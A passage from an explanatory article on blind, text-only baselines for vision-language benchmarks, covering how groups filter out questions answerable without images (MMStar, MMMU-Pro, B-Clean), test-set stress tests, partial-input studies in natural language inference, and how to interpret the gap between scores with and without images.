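Longer training with real diagrams could even make this ability worse. In two runs of 400 steps, accuracy on the geometry problems rose from 17.5% to about 44% and 45%, but the share of named-point pairs with both answers right fell from 45.5% to about 41%. These runs also differed in other ways, such as updating the image encoder, so the length of training may not be the only cause.

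How much a model gains from training without images depends on the training questions. Ye and colleagues also trained models on their paired plots of labelled points. Without the plots, the seven-billion-parameter model got 133 of 46,080 attempts right, so it could get almost no reward unless it used the image. Thirty training steps with the real plots raised its accuracy on new, more crowded plots from 42.5% to 74.0%. Training on gray canvases produced almost no improvement, and over four repetitions the models trained on real plots finished an average of 35 percentage points ahead.

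In a final variation, the model trained on the real plots along with a written description of each one, from which it could often read the answer. It earned nearly the same rewards in training as before, but when tested with the plots alone, it gained 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 for models trained without the descriptions.

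## Finding and removing questions that do not need the image

Since 2024, several groups have filtered benchmarks by removing questions that a blind model can answer. Deciding which questions to remove is hard, because a correct blind answer may come from general knowledge, a pattern in the benchmark or a lucky guess.

### Filtering with panels of blind models

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, gave language models only the text of six popular benchmarks. Some questions did not need the image. "What is the capital of Nebraska?" came with a map but can be answered from general knowledge, and "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" contains its own answer. On ScienceQA, 57.2% of the questions were each answered correctly by at least six of eight strong models.

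They used the same eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro, to build MMStar:

1. Each model answered all 22,401 questions without the images.
2. Chen and colleagues removed every question that three or more models got right, which left 11,607.
3. Three experts checked that the remaining questions needed the image and chose 1,500 of them, mostly ones that call for advanced skills, with 250 for each of six abilities.

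Before filtering, the eight models averaged 40.0% over the six benchmarks, where random guessing scores 18.7%. On MMStar they averaged 19.4%, and none reached the 24.6% expected from guessing.

The below-chance scores have two likely causes. The first is that models sometimes refuse to answer. GPT-4 Turbo got only 2.4% of MMStar's questions about an image's overall content right. The smallest of the 22 language models tested scored highest, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its refusing least often. The second cause is the filter, which tends to remove questions that models guessed correctly. If all eight models had guessed at random among four options, the rule would still have removed 32% of the questions, and the models would have scored only 16% on the rest. The 14 models not used in the filtering are a fairer test. They averaged 20.2%, which is still below chance, so refusals probably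 explain much of the shortfall.

The filter did not reliably make images matter more. Chen and colleagues report scores with and without images for ten vision-language models on both the original benchmarks and MMStar. The gap between the two scores was wider on MMStar for four models, narrower for five and the same for one. LLaVA-1.5-7B's gap fell from 15.5 points to 10.7 because the reviewers had chosen harder questions and its score with images fell too.

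Chen and colleagues also wanted to remove questions that had leaked into training data. Part of their evidence of leakage was that the vision-language model Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% on MMMU without images, 17.9 points more than the language model it was built from. But that language model gained 9.4 points when shown two worked examples first, a method they used to reduce refusals and standardise answer formats. So about half of the difference can be explained without leakage.

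*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reduced the role of luck by repeating the blind test. Four open language models answered each MMMU question ten times without the image, and had to give an answer even if they responded that they needed it. A model counted as able to answer a question if it was right more than five times, and questions that at least three of the four models could answer were removed. One question that a blind model answered asks for the five stages of a viral infection shown in a figure, but only one option lists them in a possible order.

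Yue and colleagues drew 1,800 of the remaining questions, spread evenly over 30 subjects. Human experts, helped by language models, then raised the number of options from four to ten. They also discarded 70 questions that had no clear connection to their images. Yue and colleagues report that the filtering and the extra options together greatly reduced text-only accuracy.

Scores with the image fell as well. GPT-4o scored 69.1% on MMMU, 64.7% on the filtered questions with four options and 54.0% with ten. Part of the last drop comes from fewer lucky guesses. If a model guesses whenever it does not know the answer, the last two scores correspond to knowing 53% and 47% of the answers, a drop of about six points instead of 11.

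A filter of this kind also goes out of date, because it removes only the questions that the models used for filtering can answer without the image. MMMU-Pro's filter used four models in 2024. Asadi and colleagues found that three leading models from 2025 answered 45–50% of the benchmark's questions without the images.

Researchers still use the method, with newer models. In June 2026, Yuan and colleagues started with 23,250 questions and removed 9,465 on which five blind models averaged more than 50% over eight attempts each, or more than 80% for yes/no questions. They then removed questions that were too easy or faulty. Together, these steps lowered the average score of 27 vision-language models by 20.3 points but hardly changed their ranking (a rank correlation of 0.98).

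Ok, Kang and Lee (2026), in *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks*, worked with 43 benchmarks and removed questions that at least two-thirds of their blind models could answer, wherever they had enough blind scores. To choose among the remaining questions, they also used a measure that requires no answers. A separate model turns the question into one vector without the image, *E*_L, and another with it, *E*_VL, and the measure is

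vision dependence = 1 − cos(*E*_L, *E*_VL).

A high value means the image changes the vector a lot. It does not prove that the answer depends on the image, since an irrelevant photograph could change the vector too.

### Training on the test set

A panel of blind models can miss questions that become easy once a model has learned the benchmark's patterns. In November 2025, Brown and colleagues published a stress test to find such questions, which they revised in October 2026. They train the text-only Qwen2-7B on four-fifths of the benchmark's test set, score it on the remaining fifth, and rotate until every question has a score. They then subtract the score the same model gets without this training. On multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability the model gives to the correct option, and on questions with numerical answers, close answers earn partial credit.

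The procedure took about 36 minutes on one GPU for the 5,130 questions in VSI-Bench. The table shows the results for five benchmarks, including CV-Bench, which asks about counts, positions and distances in photographs. The last column gives GPT-4o's blind accuracy on multiple-choice questions, a different measure from the others. Brown and colleagues calculated the differences before rounding.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Difference | GPT-4o without images |
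|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | – |

The score before training reflects what the model had already learned. The change in score after training shows how much it could learn from the other questions in the test. It could learn a lot on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, which use question templates. In CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer, for example, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, and a bookcase is never the right answer in the 42 questions that include one.

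On MMMU, training on the other questions did not help, but GPT-4o answered more than half of the multiple-choice questions without the images. Brown and colleagues conclude that blind success on MMMU comes mostly from knowledge from earlier training. That knowledge could include memorised MMMU questions, and the stress test cannot separate these from general knowledge.

Patterns in a benchmark are not perfectly separate from knowledge about the world. For example, VSI-Bench asks for the sizes of objects, and nearly all its dishwashers are about 90 cm along their longest side. A model that learns this from the test set learns a pattern in the benchmark, but also a fact about dishwashers that it may have partly learned already.

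The exact differences also depend on the scoring. When scored by how often the model's top choice is correct, the gain from training on MMMU is 5.4 points instead of −0.7, about the same as on MMStar. On CV-Bench, the untrained model often began its answer with a word instead of an option letter, and Brown and colleagues scored these answers as random guesses. Counting them as wrong would raise the difference from 13.1 points to 18.4. The VSI-Bench result is more stable. Several VSI-Bench questions are about the same room, but keeping those questions in the same fifth of the test lowered the gain only from 17.9 points to 17.0.

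These patterns affect ordinary training too. Brown and colleagues trained the vision-language model LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 new questions about other rooms, made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so the gain with video is weak evidence that the model became much better at understanding space.

### Comparing pruning with random removal

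The stress test scores each question separately, so a benchmark's makers can remove the questions that are easiest to answer from text. Brown and colleagues remove them in batches and repeat the test after each batch, because removing questions can create new patterns. For example, if "2" is the usual answer to counting questions and they remove most of the questions with that answer, "3" may become the best guess.

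For their main revised benchmark, VSI-Bench-Debiased, they wrote filters by hand for each type of question, using statistics such as how close an object's size is to the average for its category. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions (54.0%).

To check that the choice of questions mattered, they also removed 54% of the questions at random, ten times. The table shows the results for the version of LLaVA-Video-7B trained on the 10,000 extra questions.

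| Test set | With video | Without video | Vision gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| VSI-Bench-Debiased | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
| Random removal (average) | – | – | 12.4 |

Random removal should leave the gap unchanged on average, so its main use is to show how much the gap varies by chance. The standard deviation was 0.6 points, so a rise of 4.3 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap for Cambrian-S, a video model designed for spatial questions, also widened, from 19.2 to 26.0 points with the filters, compared with 19.4 after random removal.

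The filters still removed many questions on which the video helped. A gap of 12.4 points on 5,130 questions amounts to about 636 correct answers, and a gap of 16.7 points on the remaining 2,362 amounts to about 394. The filters therefore removed 54% of the questions and 38% of the video's contribution. That is better than random removal, which would lose 54% of both, but the filters were far from cleanly separating the questions on which the video helped from the rest.

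The gap changed by less than one point for four of the seven models tested. These models started with lower blind scores, so they had probably learned fewer of the patterns that the filters target.

Automatic pruning had a smaller effect than the handwritten filters. Brown and colleagues computed stress-test scores for the questions with a simpler statistical model that uses features such as an object's average size. When they used these scores to remove 54% of the questions, working within each question type, the trained LLaVA-Video-7B's gap was between 14.1 and 14.7 points. When they removed 19.5% without separating the questions by type, the gap was 12.4 points.

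They also pruned MMMU but expected little effect, because the stress test had found little to learn. Removing 100 questions moved another model's gap from 6.7 points to 7.5, within the 4.6 to 8.8 range from 1,000 random removals. Brown and colleagues call this a weak check, since the same model's gap had barely changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased either.

There is no single correct set of questions to remove. The language model and the simpler statistical model selected largely different questions. The handwritten filters also changed the mix of questions, removing 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues did not repeat the stress test on VSI-Bench-Debiased, so the debiased benchmark may contain new patterns. They recommend using it alongside the original benchmark, not as a replacement.

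### Deleting everything that any compared model answers blind

Asadi and colleagues proposed a stricter filter, B-Clean, for comparing a particular group of models. Each model answers the whole benchmark without images, and B-Clean deletes every question that any of them gets right. The models then answer the remaining questions with the images. The table shows each model's accuracy on three benchmarks before and after cleaning.

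| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

B-Clean removed about three-quarters of each benchmark. This is surprising for *MicroVQA*, because Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues (2025) had worked hard to remove shortcuts from its text. Biologists wrote questions about microscope images, and a language model made them multiple-choice. GPT-4o answered 93% of the first multiple-choice versions correctly without the images. The researchers then had one language model explain how it reached each answer and another rewrite the question and distractors so that the same reasoning would fail.

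A large part of what B-Clean removes can be put down to luck. Suppose that three models know nothing and guess independently among five options. Each has a 0.8 chance of being wrong, so the share of questions that at least one of them gets right is

1 − 0.8³ = 0.488.

B-Clean would delete 49% of the benchmark even if every question needed the image. With four options per question, it would delete 58%. Adding more models increases the share deleted, and ten models guessing among five options would delete 89%.

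Other filters require several models to agree, so lucky guesses affect them less. The table shows how many four-option questions each filter would remove if every model guessed randomly once per question and kept that answer.

| Filter | Removes a question if | Removed by guessing alone |
|---|---|---|
| B-Clean | any of 3 models is right | 58% |
| MMStar | at least 3 of 8 models are right | 32% |
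| Yuan and colleagues' filter | 5 models average more than 50% | 10% |
| MMMU-Pro | at least 3 of 4 models are usually right | 5% |

If the models guessed afresh on each attempt, the last two figures would be close to zero, because both filters use repeated attempts.

Real models do better than random guessing, but the MicroVQA results suggest that chance still played a large part. The three models answered an average of 40% of the questions correctly without the image. Their correct answers were spread across the questions almost as if they were independent, whereas the models would tend to get the same questions right if a fixed group were answerable from the text. Independence would have left 21% of the questions, and B-Clean left 23%. The overlap was greater on the other two benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, independence would have left 15%, and B-Clean left 25%.

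One explanation is that the text of many MicroVQA questions rules out some options without determining the answer. A model that narrows five options to two or three and guesses among them will be right about 40% of the time. Answering the question reliably still requires the image, but with three such models, B-Clean would delete it 78% of the time.

### Why a model with images can score below chance

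After cleaning, GPT-5.1 got 37 of 240 MicroVQA questions right with the images (15.4%). Random guessing would average 20% if every question had five options. Burgess and colleagues give a random baseline of 22.0% for the full benchmark, so some questions must have fewer. Even at 20%, a random guesser would get 48 right on average, and would get 37 or fewer only about one time in 20.

Selecting questions by the model's own blind answers can produce such a score. Take 1,000 five-option questions that are too hard for a model even with the image. Without the image, it guesses 200 correctly, and B-Clean deletes those. The other 800 are exactly the questions on which its guess was wrong. If the model falls back on the same guess when it gets the image, it will be wrong on all 800. If it guesses afresh, it will get 160 right, or 20%. More generally, if it repeats its blind answer on a share *r*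 of the questions and guesses afresh on the rest, its expected score is

(1 − *r*) × *c*,

where *c* is the chance level. Repeating half of its answers would give it 10%.

A model can therefore score below chance even if it uses the images. For example, if GPT-5.1 repeated its blind answer on half of the questions where the image did not help, it could score 15.4% by reading the correct answer from the image on about 6% of the questions that B-Clean keeps. The fall from 61.5% to 15.4% is also not necessarily due to text shortcuts, because B-Clean deletes even questions that a model can answer properly from the image if any of the three models happened to guess them correctly without it.

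Some of the fall may come from how B-Clean selects questions. When the text suggests a wrong option, all three models are likely to answer wrongly without the image, so B-Clean keeps the question. The cleaned test then contains an unusually large share of questions with misleading text, which may be harder even for a model that uses the image well.

Asadi and colleagues warn that the cleaned scores are relative, and should not be treated as absolute measures of visual ability or compared with the scores of models that took no part in the cleaning. They also report that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places in the ranking on two of the three benchmarks. After cleaning, the two models were one or two points apart, or about five to ten questions. The larger change was on MMMU-Pro, where GPT-5.1 had led by eight points before the cleaning.

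Even a relative comparison can be unfair if one model repeats its blind guesses more often than another. Using a separate group of models to choose the questions would largely avoid this problem, because a model's score would no longer depend on its own unlucky guesses. Repeating the blind test with the options reordered would also help separate questions a model can reliably answer without the image from those it got right once by chance.

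## What a blind score does and does not prove

A blind score measures a system that had no image, but people use it to draw conclusions about the benchmark and about systems that did have the image. Much of the clearest work on drawing such conclusions comes from natural language inference, a text-only task with a similar structure to VQA. A system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). A hypothesis-only baseline withholds the premise, just as a question-only baseline withholds the image.

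### A low blind score

A blind score is only a lower bound on what the text gives away, as Brown and colleagues' results on VSI-Bench showed.

Even a perfect blind model would miss shortcuts that need both inputs. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrates this with two altered versions of SNLI, a large inference dataset whose premises are image captions. In the first version, every hypothesis appears three times, once with each label, and the premise is replaced by the name of the label. A hypothesis-only model therefore cannot beat chance, while a model that also sees the premise can copy the answer from it.

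A premise-only baseline would expose that trick, so the second version splits the answer between two code words. One goes in the premise and the other in the hypothesis:

| | Hypothesis contains B | Hypothesis contains D | Hypothesis contains F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise contains A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| Premise contains C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| Premise contains E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

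Each code word occurs with all three labels, so one word alone does not help predict the label. If the dataset contains only these nine combinations, both single-input baselines score at chance, but a model that sees both words can score 100% without understanding anything. A natural equivalent in VQA is the rule that "sport" in the question and a racket in the picture mean "tennis".

Feng and colleagues also found a shortcut of this kind in the real SNLI. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 70.1%, and adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. In one example, adding "camera" to the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" correctly switched the classifier's answer to "contradiction". The most similar training examples included children smiling at cameras. Some of the gain may come from fair guesses, since people tend to smile at cameras, but it clearly did not require understanding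 the premise.

### A high blind score

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) argue that a strong partial-input baseline does not establish what the full model has learned. Their thought experiment resembles the case of a student who learns a task from exercises that contain accidental clues to the answers. The student could rely on the clues, but might still learn to do the task properly.

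They tested whether models relied on the hypothesis alone by rewriting the premise and leaving the hypothesis unchanged. They edited examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly. One hypothesis, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", originally came with a premise about a green field, which contradicts it. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the correct label becomes "entailment". A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would repeat its old answer and be wrong. The method resembles complementary pairs in VQA.

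On the ordinary SNLI test, the language model RoBERTa scored 70% with the hypothesis alone and 91% with both sentences. With both sentences, it averaged 73% on 300 edited SNLI examples. It also scored about 75% on another 300 from a related task, in which a further sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely, so it must have used the context. The exception was SNLI examples edited from "neutral" to "entailment", where it got only 42% right. The model may still have relied partly on the hypothesis, since its SNLI score fell from 91% to 73%, but the edited examples may also be harder.

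Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, extended the question to ten datasets. They replaced one part of each input with the corresponding part of a random example and counted how often the model changed its answer. They left out cases where the model had already given the answer expected for a mismatched pair, such as "neutral".

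High partial-input scores were a poor predictor of how often full models changed their answers. On MNLI, another inference dataset, hypothesis-only models scored up to 26 points above a baseline that always picks the most common label, and full models changed their answers in only 47–82% of cases. On three reading-comprehension datasets, partial-input models scored 32–71 points above that baseline, yet full models changed their answers more than 95% of the time.

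On VQA v2, the vision-language model BLIP changed its answer 65% of the time when given a different image and 90% of the time when given a different question. The question therefore had more influence by Elazar and colleagues' own measure, though they describe the result as greater attentiveness to images. The 65% slightly understates the image's influence, because the old answer was still correct in four of the 25 image swaps they checked by hand.

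Models can differ in this way without differing in ordinary accuracy. Adding mismatched sentence pairs to a model's MNLI training raised its rate of changed answers from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy stayed at 89.3%. The new model may only have learned to detect when two sentences share few words, and Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass their test this way.

### How many answers did the image change?

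Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without the images and 80 with them. It is tempting to conclude that it needed the image for 20 questions, but the two scores fit a range of possibilities:

| Questions answered correctly | Fewest new answers | Most new answers |
|---|---|---|
| With and without the image | 60 | 40 |
| Only with the image | 20 | 40 |
| Only without the image | 0 | 20 |
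| Neither way | 20 | 0 |

If *G* is the share of questions that the model gets right only with the image, and *L* is the share it gets right only without it, then

vision gap = *G* − *L*.

The model makes 20 errors with the image, so *L* is at most 20% and *G* lies between 20% and 40%.

Large gains and losses can cancel out in an accuracy difference. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) applies the same equation to a text task in which a system must find the step where an AI agent went wrong. GPT-4.1, which read everything up to the current step, and a word-based classifier, which read only the current step, each got 82 of 163 cases right. The accuracy difference was zero, but they shared only 36 correct cases, and each got 46 cases right that the other got wrong.

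Adding images can also lower accuracy. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) tested GLM-5.2, a language model with added image input. Images raised its accuracy by 24.4 points on questions about spatial relations but lowered it by 14.1 points on questions about which surface reflects more light. The model must therefore have answered at least 14% of the reflection questions correctly without the image and incorrectly with it.

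The model may also have used the image for the 40 to 60 answers it got right both with and without it. A model can answer "yellow" from the language prior when the image is missing and from the image when it is present.

Some correct blind answers are also lucky guesses. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, gave GPT-6 Astra 522 tasks, three times each, without the images or videos. The model scored 6.6%, compared with 53.6% when it had them. It passed 67 tasks blind at least once but only four on all three attempts, so it could not reliably solve most of the tasks it had passed. On one task, it correctly guessed blind that a puck had passed on a player's left, but answered wrong all three times when it had the visual material.

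A correct blind answer is harder to attribute to luck when the question offers no options to guess from. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* measured how often at least one of five models answered a question correctly without its image. This happened for 61.0% of multiple-choice questions, less than the 69.9% expected from independent guessing. It also happened for 17.5% of open-ended questions that did not ask for yes or no, and many of those correct answers probably came from knowledge or from clues in the text.

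### Removing the interaction between text and image

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, proposed a test of whether a model combines its two inputs or merely adds up separate evidence from each. It replaces the model's scores with those of the closest function of the form

*f̂*(*t*, *v*) = *f*_T(*t*) + *f*_V(*v*),

where *t* is the text and *v* the image. The bag-of-words model by Zhou and colleagues has this form, so a photograph adds the same amount to an answer's score whatever the question.

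To find the closest function, Hessel and Lee run the original model *f* on every combination of the *N* texts and *N* images in a test set, including mismatched ones. For each original pair (*t*_i, *v*_i), the new score is

*f̂*(*t*_i, *v*_i) = (1/*N*) Σ_j *f*(*t*_i, *v*_j) + (1/*N*) Σ_j *f*(*t*_j, *v*_i) − (1/*N*²) Σ_j Σ_k *f*(*t*_j, *v*_k).

The first term is the text's average score over all images, and the second is the image's average score over all texts. Both contain the overall average, so the third term subtracts it once. Hessel and Lee prove that no other function of this form has a smaller total squared difference from the original scores over all *N*² combinations.

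Take a photograph of a dog, a photograph of a cat, and the questions "Is there a dog?" and "Is there a cat?". A good model might give "yes" these scores:

| | Dog photograph | Cat photograph |
|---|---|---|
| "Is there a dog?" | +1 | −1 |
| "Is there a cat?" | −1 | +1 |

Every row and column averages zero, as does the whole table, so every new score is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0. The model can no longer answer, because its answers depended entirely on matching the question to the photograph.

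In an example by Hessel and Lee, a text's score averages −0.4 over all images, its image's score averages 0.2 over all texts, and the overall average is 0.6. The new score is −0.4 + 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8. The original score was −1.3, so if a negative score means "no", the decision stays the same. None of the three decisions in the example changes.

They applied the test to LXMERT, a leading VQA model of the time, and to the best of several models on seven social-media tasks. The table shows some of the results. The measures differ between tasks, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

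| Task | Constant answer | Original model | Interaction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 23.4 | 70.3 | 40.5 |
| GQA | 18.1 | 60.3 | 41.0 |
| Sentiment of Twitter posts | 66.2 | 80.9 | 80.7 |
| Popularity of Reddit posts | 50.0 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| How text and image relate in Twitter posts | 17.2 | 53.4 | 51.0 |

LXMERT clearly combined the question with the image on VQA v2 and GQA, but removing the interaction between text and image made almost no difference on six of the seven social-media tasks.

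Comparing two models' scores can mislead about whether combining text and image helps. In the sentiment result, a model capable of combining them scored almost five points more than a simple additive one, but it kept nearly all of that advantage when Hessel and Lee removed the interaction between text and image, so most of the advantage must have come from something else.

A model whose results do not change under this test may still depend heavily on the image. A smiling face could make "positive" more likely whatever the caption, and the additive function would preserve that effect. The result also applies only to one model on one dataset and does not show what the task requires. The test takes a lot of computation, since 500 examples require 250,000 runs. It also needs a score for every possible answer, which makes it awkward to use with models that write free-form replies.

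### Shortcuts in the image

Benchmark makers who check only for text shortcuts can miss items that a model can answer without reading the question. In *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026) checked 23 benchmarks for both problems. They replaced the image, the question or both with ones from other items, kept the answer options in place, and took a majority vote of three open models.

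| Benchmark | Correct inputs | Correct question only | Correct image only | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D | 77 | 61 | 30 | 26 |
| MMMU | 45 | 38 | 31 | 27 |
| MMMU-Pro | 25 | 16 | 18 | 14 |
| MMStar | 50 | 23 | 34 | 24 |
| SEED-Bench | 75 | 37 | 50 | 30 |
| MMBench (English) | 84 | 37 | 72 | 31 |
| POPE | 90 | 56 | 50 | 50 |

On MMBench, a general test of visual abilities, the correct image raised accuracy by 41 points even when paired with an unrelated question. On MMStar, which its makers had filtered to remove text shortcuts, the models scored at the same level with the correct question alone as with random inputs, but ten points higher with the correct image alone.

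Madaan and colleagues conclude that efforts to remove text shortcuts have often introduced image shortcuts. Their evidence for this is weak because they compare different benchmarks rather than the same benchmark before and after such a change. MMMU and its filtered version, MMMU-Pro, come closest to a before-and-after comparison. The advantage from having only the correct question fell from 11 points to 2, while the advantage from having only the correct image stayed at about 4. Filtering here left the image shortcut in place but did not make it larger in absolute terms.

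Answering correctly without the question is also less of a problem than it sounds, because the model may still need the picture. In one example, the picture shows two creatures and the options are "competitive", "parasitic", "symbiotic" and "predatory". A model can infer from the options that the missing question is about how the creatures relate, then answer it from the picture.

Only four of the 23 benchmarks seemed to require both inputs: POPE, MME, V\* and a set of questions about COCO photographs. Even on these four, averages hid some shortcuts. When the models had only the correct question, they scored 54% on COCO questions about relative location, compared with 32% for random inputs. On counting questions they scored 4%, compared with 22% for random inputs. The two differences largely cancelled out, so the overall score looked like chance.

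*Jako Tako or Fluent?* presents a Polish benchmark that was checked for both problems as it was written. If models given the image but not the question chose the right option more than about 60% of the time, annotators reviewed the item and, for example, wrote better distractors or made it open-ended. They also rewrote or removed questions that models could answer without the image.

### The case for always reporting single-input baselines

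*Shifting the Baseline* (Thomason, Gordon and Bisk, 2018) argues that every new multimodal result should come with a language-only and a vision-only baseline. Random guessing and always giving the most common answer are too weak as comparisons, because a trained model can easily learn more about a dataset than its most common answer.

How much a model seems to gain from understanding the task depends on the baseline, as results from EQA show. In EQA, an agent answers questions about a simulated house. The full model scored 64.0% when it followed the correct route through the house, which is 44 points more than always giving the most common answer (19.8%). A vision-only model scored 44.2% and a language-only model 48.8%, so the full model's gain over the better of these was only 15 points.

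Single-input baselines can beat the full model. In one navigation task, agents followed written directions through unfamiliar homes. An agent without vision reached its destination 22.1% of the time, compared with 19.6% for the full model. When Thomason and colleagues trained the agents on their own moves instead of always keeping them on the correct route, the full model succeeded 21.8% of the time and the agent without vision only 13.9%. The first result was therefore due to a problem with how the full model had learned and did not show that vision was useless for the task.

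The proposal takes little effort to follow and is hard to object to. But Thomason and colleagues go too far in suggesting that a model that beats such baselines is solving the task. The code-word dataset would pass both checks even though it requires no understanding.

### Three views of a high blind score

Researchers who agree on all these results can still disagree about what to do with a benchmark on which blind systems score well.

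**A test that models can pass without the images does not measure vision.** A test score is evidence of an ability only if systems without that ability score worse. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a particular model used the image, because you couldn't tell from its score. It also doesn't matter whether models answer from the text by using common sense or a quirk of the dataset. Brown and colleagues count any pattern that makes the image redundant as a shortcut, "regardless of origin", and warn that "if a benchmark *can* be gamed, it *will* be". On MMMU, they found that giving a vision-language model a larger language model raised its score more than giving it the images did.

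*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that Gemma4-31B scored 100% without the images on a set of multiple-choice questions about volume, so that set cannot test vision. On other tasks in the same benchmark, models lost up to 60 points without the images. Most benchmarks lie between these extremes, and scores well above the best blind score can still provide information about vision.

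*Not Another Text Benchmark* (Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence for this view. It tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions about what happened before or after an event in a video, and accuracy fell by more than 40 points when the answer options were video frames instead of text. But some of the wrong options were the correct frames in reverse order, so the visual version was probably harder for reasons unrelated to text shortcuts.

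Priors are knowledge that a good system should use. Suppose 80% of the bananas people ask about are yellow and the rest are green, and a green banana is twice as likely as a yellow one to produce a particular blurred photograph. By Bayes' rule, the odds are 0.8 × 1 to 0.2 × 2, or two to one in favour of yellow. A system that ignored the prior would answer "green" and be wrong for two-thirds of such photographs. A benchmark that penalised systems for using the prior would therefore reward less accurate answers.

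On reflectance, GLM-5.2 scored 28.4% with the image and about 42.5% without it, so it would have done better using only the text. Hessel and Lee write that rebalancing data collected from real social networks can hide the patterns a researcher wants to study.

This defence works only for priors that also hold where people will use the system. Bananas are usually yellow everywhere, but "2" is the usual answer to counting questions only in some datasets. Even when a prior holds, a model should answer "green" if the photograph clearly shows a green banana. Tests with changed answer frequencies help show whether a model relies on dataset-specific priors, and complementary pairs help show whether it lets the image override a prior.

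The vision gap, which is the score with images minus the blind score, matters more than the absolute score. A high blind score need not ruin a benchmark if researchers subtract it, just as drug trials compare treated patients with patients given a placebo because some would have recovered anyway. Researchers can then keep realistic questions, including ones with strong priors, and still measure what the image adds.

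Subtracting a model's blind score from its score with images is an imperfect measure of how well it uses them. A model that scores 90% blind can gain at most ten points, however well it uses images. The difference can also reflect failures that have little to do with vision. On tasks with several images, GLM-5.2 scored 39.6% with the images and 37.8% without, according to the adapter study. But 44.5% of its replies with images contained no readable answer, compared with 1.7% without. If unreadable replies were counted as errors, about 71% of its readable answers were correct with images, compared with 38% without. However, with images it may have given readable answers mainly to the easier questions.

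Translation systems with a small gap between their scores with and without images still used the images when researchers hid words from the captions, so a small gap does not prove that a system cannot use images. Nor does a growing gap prove that a system has learned to see better. Training on gray canvases widened the gap for Ye and colleagues' model, although the model received no diagrams in training.

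The gap between a model's scores with and without images also depends on the questions. Ye and colleagues report that, without images, Gemma-3 kept about three-quarters of its accuracy on one set of free-form questions but scored zero when it had to read coordinates from a plot. It would therefore be wrong to say that Gemma-3 ignores images, or relies on them, without naming the test.

The three views conflict mainly when one score is used for every purpose. Someone choosing an assistant for people with poor eyesight should care about its accuracy on the questions those people ask, including any correct answers that come from language priors. A researcher with a new image encoder needs to know what the images add, and should report gains and losses separately. A benchmark maker who wants a high score to prove visual ability needs the strictest standard, because a future model may learn shortcuts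 that today's models miss.
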